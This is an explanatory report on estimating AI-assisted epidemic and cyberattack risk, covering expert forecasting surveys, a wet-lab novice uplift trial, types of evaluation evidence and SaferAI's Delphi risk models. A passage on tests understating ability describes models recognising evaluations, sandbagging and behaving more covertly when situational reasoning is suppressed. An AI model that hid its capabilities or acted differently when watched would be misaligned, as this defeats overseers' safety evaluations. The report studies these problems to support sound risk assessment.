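| Years without an epidemic | Chance of this at 0.3% a year | Chance of this at 1.5% a year | Probability that 1.5% is the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 47% |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 35% |
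| 100 | 74% | 22% | 23% |
| 250 | 47% | 2% | 5% |

It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to become 95% sure that the lower rate was right, assuming the risk never changes. But AI models, safeguards and laboratory methods may all be different within five years. One epidemic would be stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely at the higher rate. However, it would raise the probability of that rate only from 50% to 83%, and would come too late to help with the decision.

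People might not agree on whether a forecast event had happened, since the origin of an epidemic can remain in dispute for decades. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists the 1977 Russian flu as only a potential accidental release. It also cites a warning by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, that comparing forecasts of rare events such as bioterrorism with the past reveals little about the forecasts' accuracy.

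A different way to test such an estimate is to build it up from its parts. Righetti did this for a narrower danger, an attack by one to five people that starts an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model has six parameters:

- how many people there are with each level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share of those the authorities would catch or stop
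- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

One researcher estimated the current risk at 0.15% a year. He then assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and also helped attackers produce workable plans. Under these assumptions, the risk rose to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rose from about 2,000 a year to about 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

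These results are close to the institute's but only weakly confirm them, because Righetti co-authored the institute's survey and used data from a forecasting survey that the institute helped run. The main benefit of his method is that people can dispute each parameter separately.

Righetti's ranges are also very wide. His 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than eightyfold difference. His range for the current risk reaches 1.4%, which is higher than his central estimate with AI. He was more uncertain about the size of the risk than about whether AI would increase it.

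### Disagreement behind the median

The charts in the institute's summary show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might have changed if the institute had surveyed a different sample of similar experts. It does not show how much the experts disagreed, because it narrows as more people answer, even if their opinions stay far apart.

Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 2% and 10%. Their median is 0.3% and their mean is about 2.5%. One careless or extreme answer has little effect on the median. But an official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean to estimate expected losses, and it is about eight times as high. TIME described the institute's medians as the views of the "average" respondent, so its readers could not tell whether the figures were medians or means.

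Disagreement on this scale is realistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed a different group for a later laboratory trial. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. This later median is also far below 1.5%, even though o3 had already matched the virologists. The new group may have been less worried or thought that existing safeguards were working. People may also raise their estimates less when a capability arrives than they said they would.

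A panel should publish the quartiles alongside the median, and preferably every individual answer without names. It should do the same for changes in each expert's estimate, because a fivefold rise in the median could mean that nearly everyone became more worried, or that only a small group near the middle did.

### Wording and small probabilities

People are not used to thinking about chances as small as 0.3%. The institute raised this problem after its 2022 tournament, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several experiments in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0% or 100%. These tendencies suggest that the 0.3% baseline may be too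 high.

The fivefold increase might hold despite this criticism if the experts exaggerated both estimates by the same factor. But they may have exaggerated the conditional estimate more, because someone who has just given a baseline and then reads that AI can match a team of virologists may feel expected to give a higher number. The institute could test for this by asking one group the baseline question and another group the conditional question.

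The definition of the harm matters at least as much. Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language news report, describes a study in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. The question covered weapons of every kind, and $100 billion in damage counted as a catastrophe even if few people died. So although 12% looks much more alarming than 1.5% a year, the two results can't show which group was more worried about epidemics.

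Responding to doubts about the numbers, Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, stressed the direction of the change in risk. He told TIME that near-term AI capabilities could "meaningfully increase" the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and that there were good policy responses. This is a reasonable defence of acting on the survey, since DNA screening may be worth its cost even if the true risk is several times lower than forecast. It is less helpful to an official choosing between a cheap safeguard and an expensive one, because that choice depends on roughly how large the risk is.

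### Who was on the panel

Some of the experts came from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks. People who already think AI might cause an epidemic are more likely to go to such workshops, so the sample may have been more worried than biologists in general. Researchers also disagreed about the subject. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which appeared in the month the survey began, judged existing studies to be at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods.

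The best answer to this objection is that the superforecasters, whom the institute had not chosen for their interest in biology, gave similar estimates. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) reports that in the 2022 tournament, experts on biological risk generally gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters did. The agreement in 2025 makes it less likely that recruitment alone explains the result. However, superforecasters who know little about virology may have relied on the same published warnings as the experts, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

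The baseline also does not look unusually high compared with earlier forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts into annual rates. The experts' answers implied a 0.18% annual risk up to 2030 that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, while the superforecasters' answers implied 0.04%. The 2025 experts gave 0.3% for an epidemic with a threshold of only 100,000 deaths, so they seem to have been less worried than the earlier experts. But the earlier figures came from only 14 biosecurity experts, and the tournament, too, tended to recruit people who were already concerned.

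The institute could examine the effect of selection more directly by comparing the experts it found through AI-biosecurity workshops with those from molecular biology laboratories, although with 46 experts in total it could detect only a large difference. A future survey could draw laboratory biologists at random from university staff lists and report how many declined to take part.

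## The wet-laboratory trial and what different kinds of evidence show

The experts who gave the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates had to guess how much an AI model that answers virology questions well would help a beginner in a laboratory. In summer 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site measured part of this. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Half the novices had AI models, and half had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that the AI group did no better on the main measure.

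### How the trial worked

The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. If people had chosen their own group, the most enthusiastic might have picked AI, and nobody could have separated the effect of their enthusiasm from the effect of the models.

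Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The AI group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet group, but four of its members still reported occasional AI use. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

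The five tasks used low-risk materials and covered skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three "core" tasks. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it counted as a success.

### Nine successes

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If one more AI user had succeeded and one more internet user had failed, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

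The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's rate was 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate of 1.6% to 17% for the AI group. The result is compatible with AI making novices much less likely to succeed or more than doubling their success rate.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 150 people would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With so few successes, they had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, which would have raised it to about 12%.

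Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a sequence would overstate the effect, because the same model put the ratio for completing all three core tasks at 1.32.

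Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because participants had to pass the early steps of a task to reach the later ones. A few people who started well could therefore produce a lead at every step.

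Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rates. The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

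| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | AI rate divided by internet rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The superforecasters came closest, but their forecast for the AI group was still clearly too high. If the AI group's true success rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1%. The trial was much better at showing that few novices succeed than at measuring how much AI changes their chances.

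The virologists gave the worst forecasts of the success rates, but their medians implied the smallest relative benefit from AI, close to the 1.3 or 1.4 from the pooled analysis. Their main mistake was to expect the work to be much easier for beginners than it was. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. A government that wanted to know how many novices could succeed should have listened to the superforecasters, but whom it should have trusted about the effect of AI is less clear.

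The differences between the groups are also noisy. None of the four tests that Parry and colleagues report was significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the lowest p-value was 0.065. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. This makes the ranking likely for this trial, but one trial can't show that superforecasters are generally better at predicting biology experiments.

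Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates, but by their own count only 26 did, while 30 left their estimates unchanged and nine raised them.

Such a small change is reasonable because the trial tested models from 2025 and the question was about 2028. The respondents expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had also seen one another's forecasts before answering again, and their estimates moved closer together. Some of the change may therefore have come from respondents following one another, as can happen in a Delphi survey, rather than from the laboratory results.

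### Why novices did much better on a computer

In the same month as the trial report, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI helped novices substantially. The novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

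Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, and expert virologists scored 22%.

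This study had a weaker design than the laboratory trial. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with programming skills typically did one longer task each. Still, the difference is too large and consistent across the tests to dismiss.

Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. On a written test, a novice can get a good score by copying the model's answer, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In a laboratory, the novice still has to turn the answer into physical work, notice when something has gone wrong, and get every stage right within eight weeks.

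The computer-based study also suggests what kind of help the novices were getting. They outperformed the control group on seven of the eight sets of problems. In the exception, the organisers had given everyone the most important scientific paper, and the two groups scored about the same. Much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding the right information. (An incomplete set of instructions and some refusals by the models make this comparison less reliable.)

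*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses participants' notebooks and AI conversations to challenge the conclusion many people drew from the laboratory trial, that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. The notebooks show that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their final attempt and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

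The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original count implies. The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the others, so the rest might not have done as well with a correct plan. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave bad advice, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If they are right, a repeat of the trial could find a larger benefit.

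Novices have difficulty spotting such advice. In the computer-based study, AI users who said they were 100% confident averaged only about 45% accuracy. A wrong answer that loses one mark on a test can waste weeks in a laboratory.

Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) against treating inexperience as a safeguard, because they think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since five people completed the core tasks without AI. However, the organisers had supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and kept the tasks separate. An attacker would have to do everything as one project, but would probably have more than eight weeks.

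### Five kinds of evidence

The two studies disagree partly because one counted correct answers and the other counted people who finished a job. The same problem arises with all the evidence a panel might receive about a new AI hazard. Before using a percentage, panel members need to know its denominator.

| Evidence | What it samples | Denominator | Can it show what AI caused? | Time needed | When a new model makes it stale |
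|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) | A model's answers | Tasks attempted | No, only what the model can do on these tasks | Hours or days, once the test exists | Immediately, but testers can rerun it |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from a model | Often none, because testers search for failures | It can show that something is possible, but not how much AI adds | Usually days or weeks | Immediately, and repeating it takes experts' time |
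| Controlled uplift trial | People working with and without AI | People in each group | Yes, for these people, tasks and models | Months, or more than a year including preparation | Often before publication |
| Incident reports | Harms that somebody noticed and reported | Usually unknown | Seldom | Weeks or years after the harm | The record stays true, but may not apply to the new model |
| Population data | Recorded cases of a harm | The people or organisations at risk | Only with a good comparison group | Months or years | Past counts stay true, but the trend may change |

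Benchmarks are the quickest of these kinds of evidence, but their tasks are not a random sample of what users do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test with 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. A score of 70% would mean that a model solved 70 of the tasks, not that 70% of the scientists or attackers who used the model would succeed.

When models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, a developer could argue that they were unlikely to give much dangerous help. According to a METR researcher's account of the laboratory trial (METR, 2026), models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the tests can no longer rule out the danger by themselves. The trial showed that high scores can't confirm the danger either.

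In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make a model produce something dangerous. One success proves that it can happen, which may be enough to justify fixing a safeguard. But Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that red-teaming alone cannot show whether a model gives non-experts in general a material advantage over public tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

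In their own study for Amazon, Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write attack plans with or without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used it. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four areas, but the researchers confirmed a material advantage from using it in only one. A test of the model alone would have made the four areas look more alike than they were. The study measured only planning, so it can't show how many people could have carried the plans out.

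A randomised trial gives the best evidence that AI caused a difference, but only for the people and models in it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed and watching for people in the control group who use AI anyway. Active Site monitored its control group well, but it chose to add new models when they came out, including GPT-5 in the sixth week. Although this was closer to how people use AI, it means the result describes a changing set of models.

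METR reports that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which is not extreme for this field, since METR estimates that one of the leading biology benchmarks cost $2.9 million.

METR proposes running a trial about twice a year and using the results to interpret the benchmarks that companies run on every model. This would help if several trials showed that novices' success rose with benchmark scores. One trial gives only one data point on that relationship. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, but a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't take them back.

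### When tests understate what a model can do

A test measures what a model did under the test's conditions, which may be less than it can do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. People may get better at using a model over months, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

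Tests can also overstate the risk. A model may have seen the questions during training, or the testers may have removed obstacles that exist in real life, as the trial did by supplying the materials. It is hard to know in advance which errors are larger, so a panel should ask the testers what help they gave and what they left out.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) warns that frontier models can often recognise tests, and offers a method for measuring how easily models spot a particular one. This is a greater problem for tests of what a model chooses to do than for an uplift trial, which measures what people achieve. But sandbagging, in which a model holds back on purpose, could make the model look safer than it is in either kind of test.

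*SayDo* (2026) suggests how large the error could be for AI models that control simulated robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous situations when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% otherwise. If it suspected a test in one in five situations, its overall rate would be 36%, only three percentage points below the rate without suspicion. The error would be larger if the model often recognised a test without writing this down.

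The difference between 24% and 39% doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer. The model may have been more suspicious when the danger was obvious, and it might have behaved well in those cases anyway. Experiments that change the reasoning are better evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which suppressing a model's thoughts about its situation led to more covert behaviour, while adding thoughts about being in a test led to less. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a similar study in which the effects on open models' answers were small or absent. No single correction would work for every model and test.

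### From a test score to a rate of harm

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would cover only some of the steps that lead to harm. This example assigns an invented number to each step. The numbers don't describe any particular kind of attack.

| Link | Invented value | Where evidence might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 1,000 people want to cause the harm | Police and intelligence records |
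| Attempts | 1% of them make a serious attempt each year | Arrests and failed attacks |
| Access | Half of those who try get a capable model to help | Tests of safeguards |
| Success | 2% would succeed without AI, and 2.8% with it | Uplift trials |
| Defences | The authorities stop 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded | Exercises and past plots |

In this example, ten people attempt an attack each year, and without AI each has a 2% chance of succeeding if nobody intervenes. The authorities stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which leaves an average of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If AI raises the chance to 2.8% for half of the attackers, the rate becomes 0.024 a year, or one attack about every 42 years. A 1.4-fold advantage for each person with access thus raises the total risk by only a fifth.

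The example also shows that the number of people with intent is a larger source of uncertainty than the advantage. Varying the advantage from 0.74 to 2.62, the range in the pooled estimate, moves the rate from 0.017 to 0.036 attacks a year, while varying the number of people with intent from 100 to 10,000 changes the rate a hundredfold. A larger trial would narrow only the first range. For some hazards, a panel may learn more from asking a police analyst how many people have tried than from asking for another benchmark.

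The links can also affect one another. If a model makes an attack look easy, more people may try, including many who then fail. Doubling the number of attempts would by itself double the rate, a far larger effect than the change in skill. Defenders can also use AI. Attackers who know how to get past a model's safeguards may be more capable than average, so the trial's typical novice may be the wrong person to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

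The respondents in the forecasting study seem to have thought that novices' success in the laboratory was only one source of risk. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine future trials with different results. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These figures lie close to a straight line, which would put the risk at about 0.2% if no novice succeeded. On this rough reading, about two thirds of the present risk does not depend on whether novices can do the work. This makes sense because the question also covered laboratory accidents and skilled attackers.

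### When there are cases to count

Epidemiological evidence is data on how often harm occurs in a population and what it is associated with. It starts at the other end of this chain, with harms that have already happened, and researchers use it to work back to the causes. Britain's pandemic advisers had such data in early 2020. The count missed many infections, but it grew every day, and within about two weeks the advisers could use it to correct their estimate of the epidemic's doubling time.

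A panel on AI-assisted epidemics has no comparable count, and a year without an epidemic would hardly help it check its estimate. COVID-19 also had a laboratory test that could link an illness to the virus, whereas no similar test can show whether an attack depended on AI. Investigators might find the attacker's conversations with a model, but they would still have to judge what the attacker could have learned from a search engine.

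More common harms, such as online fraud, are easier to count, but it is still hard to tell how much of the total AI causes. Epidemiologists often compare people who were exposed to something with similar people who were not. This is hard to do with AI because popular models become available to millions of people almost at once, and victims rarely know whether a criminal used one. A rise in fraud after a release could also have other causes. Researchers could learn more if a company released a model in some countries before others, although criminals can work across borders.

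Databases of AI incidents collect individual cases, usually from news stories or voluntary reports. They can reveal a kind of harm nobody had thought of, but researchers can't calculate its rate without knowing how many people used the system. Suppose a database has 40 reports one year and 80 the next. If the number of users tripled, the number of reports per user fell by a third. The increase could also mean that journalists had started to look for such cases. Harms that victims never notice, or that companies keep secret, don't appear.

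A more useful report would give the model and version, what the user asked for, what help they received and whether they could easily have got it elsewhere. It would also include attempts that failed or were stopped. These are common enough to count long before a disaster, and they would give a panel some evidence about intent and attempts, which laboratory trials can't provide. AI companies already have part of this information in their records of blocked requests and closed accounts. But a request isn't necessarily a serious attempt, and many come from students, researchers and people testing the safeguards, so someone would have to check a sample before using the totals to measure threat.

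## Delphi estimates of AI-assisted cyberattack risk

Cyberattacks, unlike AI-assisted epidemics, are common enough that analysts can start from current attack rates, but they must still use judgement to estimate how much a new AI model would change those rates. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has asked panels of cybersecurity experts for these estimates and has also tried replacing the experts with language models, using versions of the Delphi method with both.

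### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In the first round, every expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of where the experts agree and differ, including the outliers' reasons. The experts revise or keep their estimates in the next round, and the rounds continue until the answers change little. Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds or disagree with a famous colleague.

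Expert elicitation is slow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and they note that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For NUREG-1150, a study of severe accident risks at five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. That effort makes sense for a plant that will run for decades, but developers may replace an AI model before the panel finishes assessing it.

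SaferAI uses a shorter version called the IDEA protocol, which has four steps:

1. **Investigate.** The experts study the question and the evidence, and each makes a first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** They look at one another's estimates and talk about them with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

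The discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording, sharing evidence and getting the experts to think harder about their reasons. They don't have to agree. For each quantity, they give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. This format is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains how SaferAI turns such estimates into a figure for annual damage. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack. A human panel estimated the effect of AI for one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies.

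| Step | What the team does | In the ransomware model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenarios | Chooses combinations of attacker, target and method | Attackers in the middle of a five-level skill scale extort small companies |
| 2. Parameters | Splits the risk into attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage | Ten quantities for the experts to estimate |
| 3. Baseline | Estimates each quantity for attackers without useful AI | For example, 10 attackers making 200 attempts each a year |
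| 4. Indicators | Picks benchmarks that show how capable an AI model is | Cybench and BountyBench |
| 5. Mapping | Asks experts how each quantity would change at different levels of AI ability | Nine experts, two rounds, five levels |
| 6. Aggregation | Combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation | A distribution of possible annual damage |

The team started from hundreds of possible combinations and kept nine scenarios that were realistic, mostly common in the past and likely to involve real help from AI. It found that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of them. Because the team picked scenarios where it expected AI to help, this result is not good evidence that AI raises the risk of most cyberattacks.

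The baseline comes from past attacks and expert review. Much of the data was two or three years old, from before attackers used AI widely. To see whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, the team gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, including three it had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the team tested only one reviewer.

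Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access), although some of the nine attacks depend on it.

For the mapping, the experts imagine that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate each quantity for attackers who have that model. As with the biology panel's conditional forecasts, experts can make these estimates before the model exists. A developer could run the benchmark on a new model and look up the estimated risk the same day. But the mapping needs tasks that current models can't solve, and these were running out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved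 about 60% by the time the report came out in December.

The experts also assume that attackers have bypassed the model's safeguards or have a modified copy, and so can use all of its capabilities. The results therefore don't measure how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk.

### How uncertainty multiplies

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose an attack has five steps, and criminals without AI have a 50% chance of completing each one. They need all five, so their chance of success is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 55%, the total becomes 0.55^5, or about 5%. AI also brings in a few more criminal groups, lets each group attack more often and slightly increases the damage.

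| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| **Expected damage each year** | **$7.5 million** | **$21.6 million** |

The expected damage almost triples, even though none of the four factors rises by more than two thirds.

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each of the four figures with AI is between half and twice the central estimate, for example between 6 and 24 groups. Multiplying the four lowest values gives $1.35 million a year, and multiplying the four highest gives $346 million. If the errors are independent, all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, and a Monte Carlo simulation like the one for Montserrat gives a narrower 90% range of about $5 million to $86 million. (This assumes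 log-normal distributions, in which the true value is as likely to be less than half the estimate as more than double it.)

The errors are probably not independent. An AI model that is unusually good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and more criminals will try an attack that often works. If the four errors always moved together, the range would be the full $1.35 million to $346 million. The average damage across the simulations would also rise, from about $31 million to about $89 million, even though each factor's central estimate would stay the same.

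SaferAI's simulation partly addresses this problem by taking all the factors in each run from the same expert, so someone who is pessimistic about everything produces a pessimistic total. But it doesn't allow for more attackers joining when success becomes more likely. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that the method probably underestimates the total if a few attacks cause enormous damage, because the experts give ranges for the average attack.

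### What the human panels estimated

SaferAI first tried the mapping step in a two-hour online workshop. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company. The experts estimated the chance that the group would then succeed in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% if the group had no help from AI.

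The organisers invited twenty experts, and nine took part. Two left after an hour, and the organisers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, leaving five with usable answers for every task. The experts considered five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

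With the AI models of early 2025, the experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35%. With a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks, they put it at 40% to 65%. Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between the two groups in which the organisers had held the discussions. These are the estimates for the fourth task:

| | First estimates | Average | Final estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
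| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 52% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 34% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups from 18 to 25 percentage points. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement and not known that similar experts could reach a very different answer. Five people are too few to show how often this happens. Still, a panel with enough members should hold at least two separate discussions and publish both results.

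Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve difficult puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware work is "messy", and that few people know how to use AI well for it. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzle scores wouldn't settle this disagreement, and they recommend uplift studies, like the laboratory trial in biology.

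The workshop had other problems that a longer one could fix. Participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task. They also had to ask how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. The discussion seemed to help with misunderstandings. On the easiest task, one expert lowered an estimate from 75% to 30% after hearing from the others.

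In the later and much more thorough ransomware study, nine experts each gave up to a hundred sets of estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability over two rounds. This kind of exercise can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and Lorenz and Fritz found that the participants had left 13% of the spaces for written reasons blank.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. The estimated damage therefore depends heavily on the answers the experts were least sure about. They also disagreed more as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that others could say which ones they dispute, which is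 hard to do with only a claim that the risk has increased "significantly".

### Language models as panellists

A month of expert time for each scenario is too much if there are many scenarios, so SaferAI had language models estimate the effect of AI in all nine and asked one expert to look for implausible values. In *Scalable Delphi*, first released in February 2026 and later revised, Lorenz and Fritz test this idea more carefully. (Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's ransomware study.)

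The panel consists of five copies of one language model, each told to answer as a different kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The copies give estimates and reasons, another copy writes an anonymous summary, and the five then revise their answers.

The first test used questions with known answers. The researchers hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores and descriptions, and asked for the missing number. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. These estimates were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other scores. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, did worse, with a correlation of 0.74 on Cybench.

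Memorisation doesn't explain the result, because the two leading models' errors were roughly three to four times as large when the researchers asked them to recall the Cybench scores without seeing any others. But the correlation for BountyBench overstates the panel's accuracy. AI agents are much better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so predicting the average score for each type of task would be enough to get a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71. The test also used only one round of answers, so it measured the models' knowledge, not whether the Delphi procedure helped.

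The ranges were less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals, so officials can't use them to plan for errors in the estimates.

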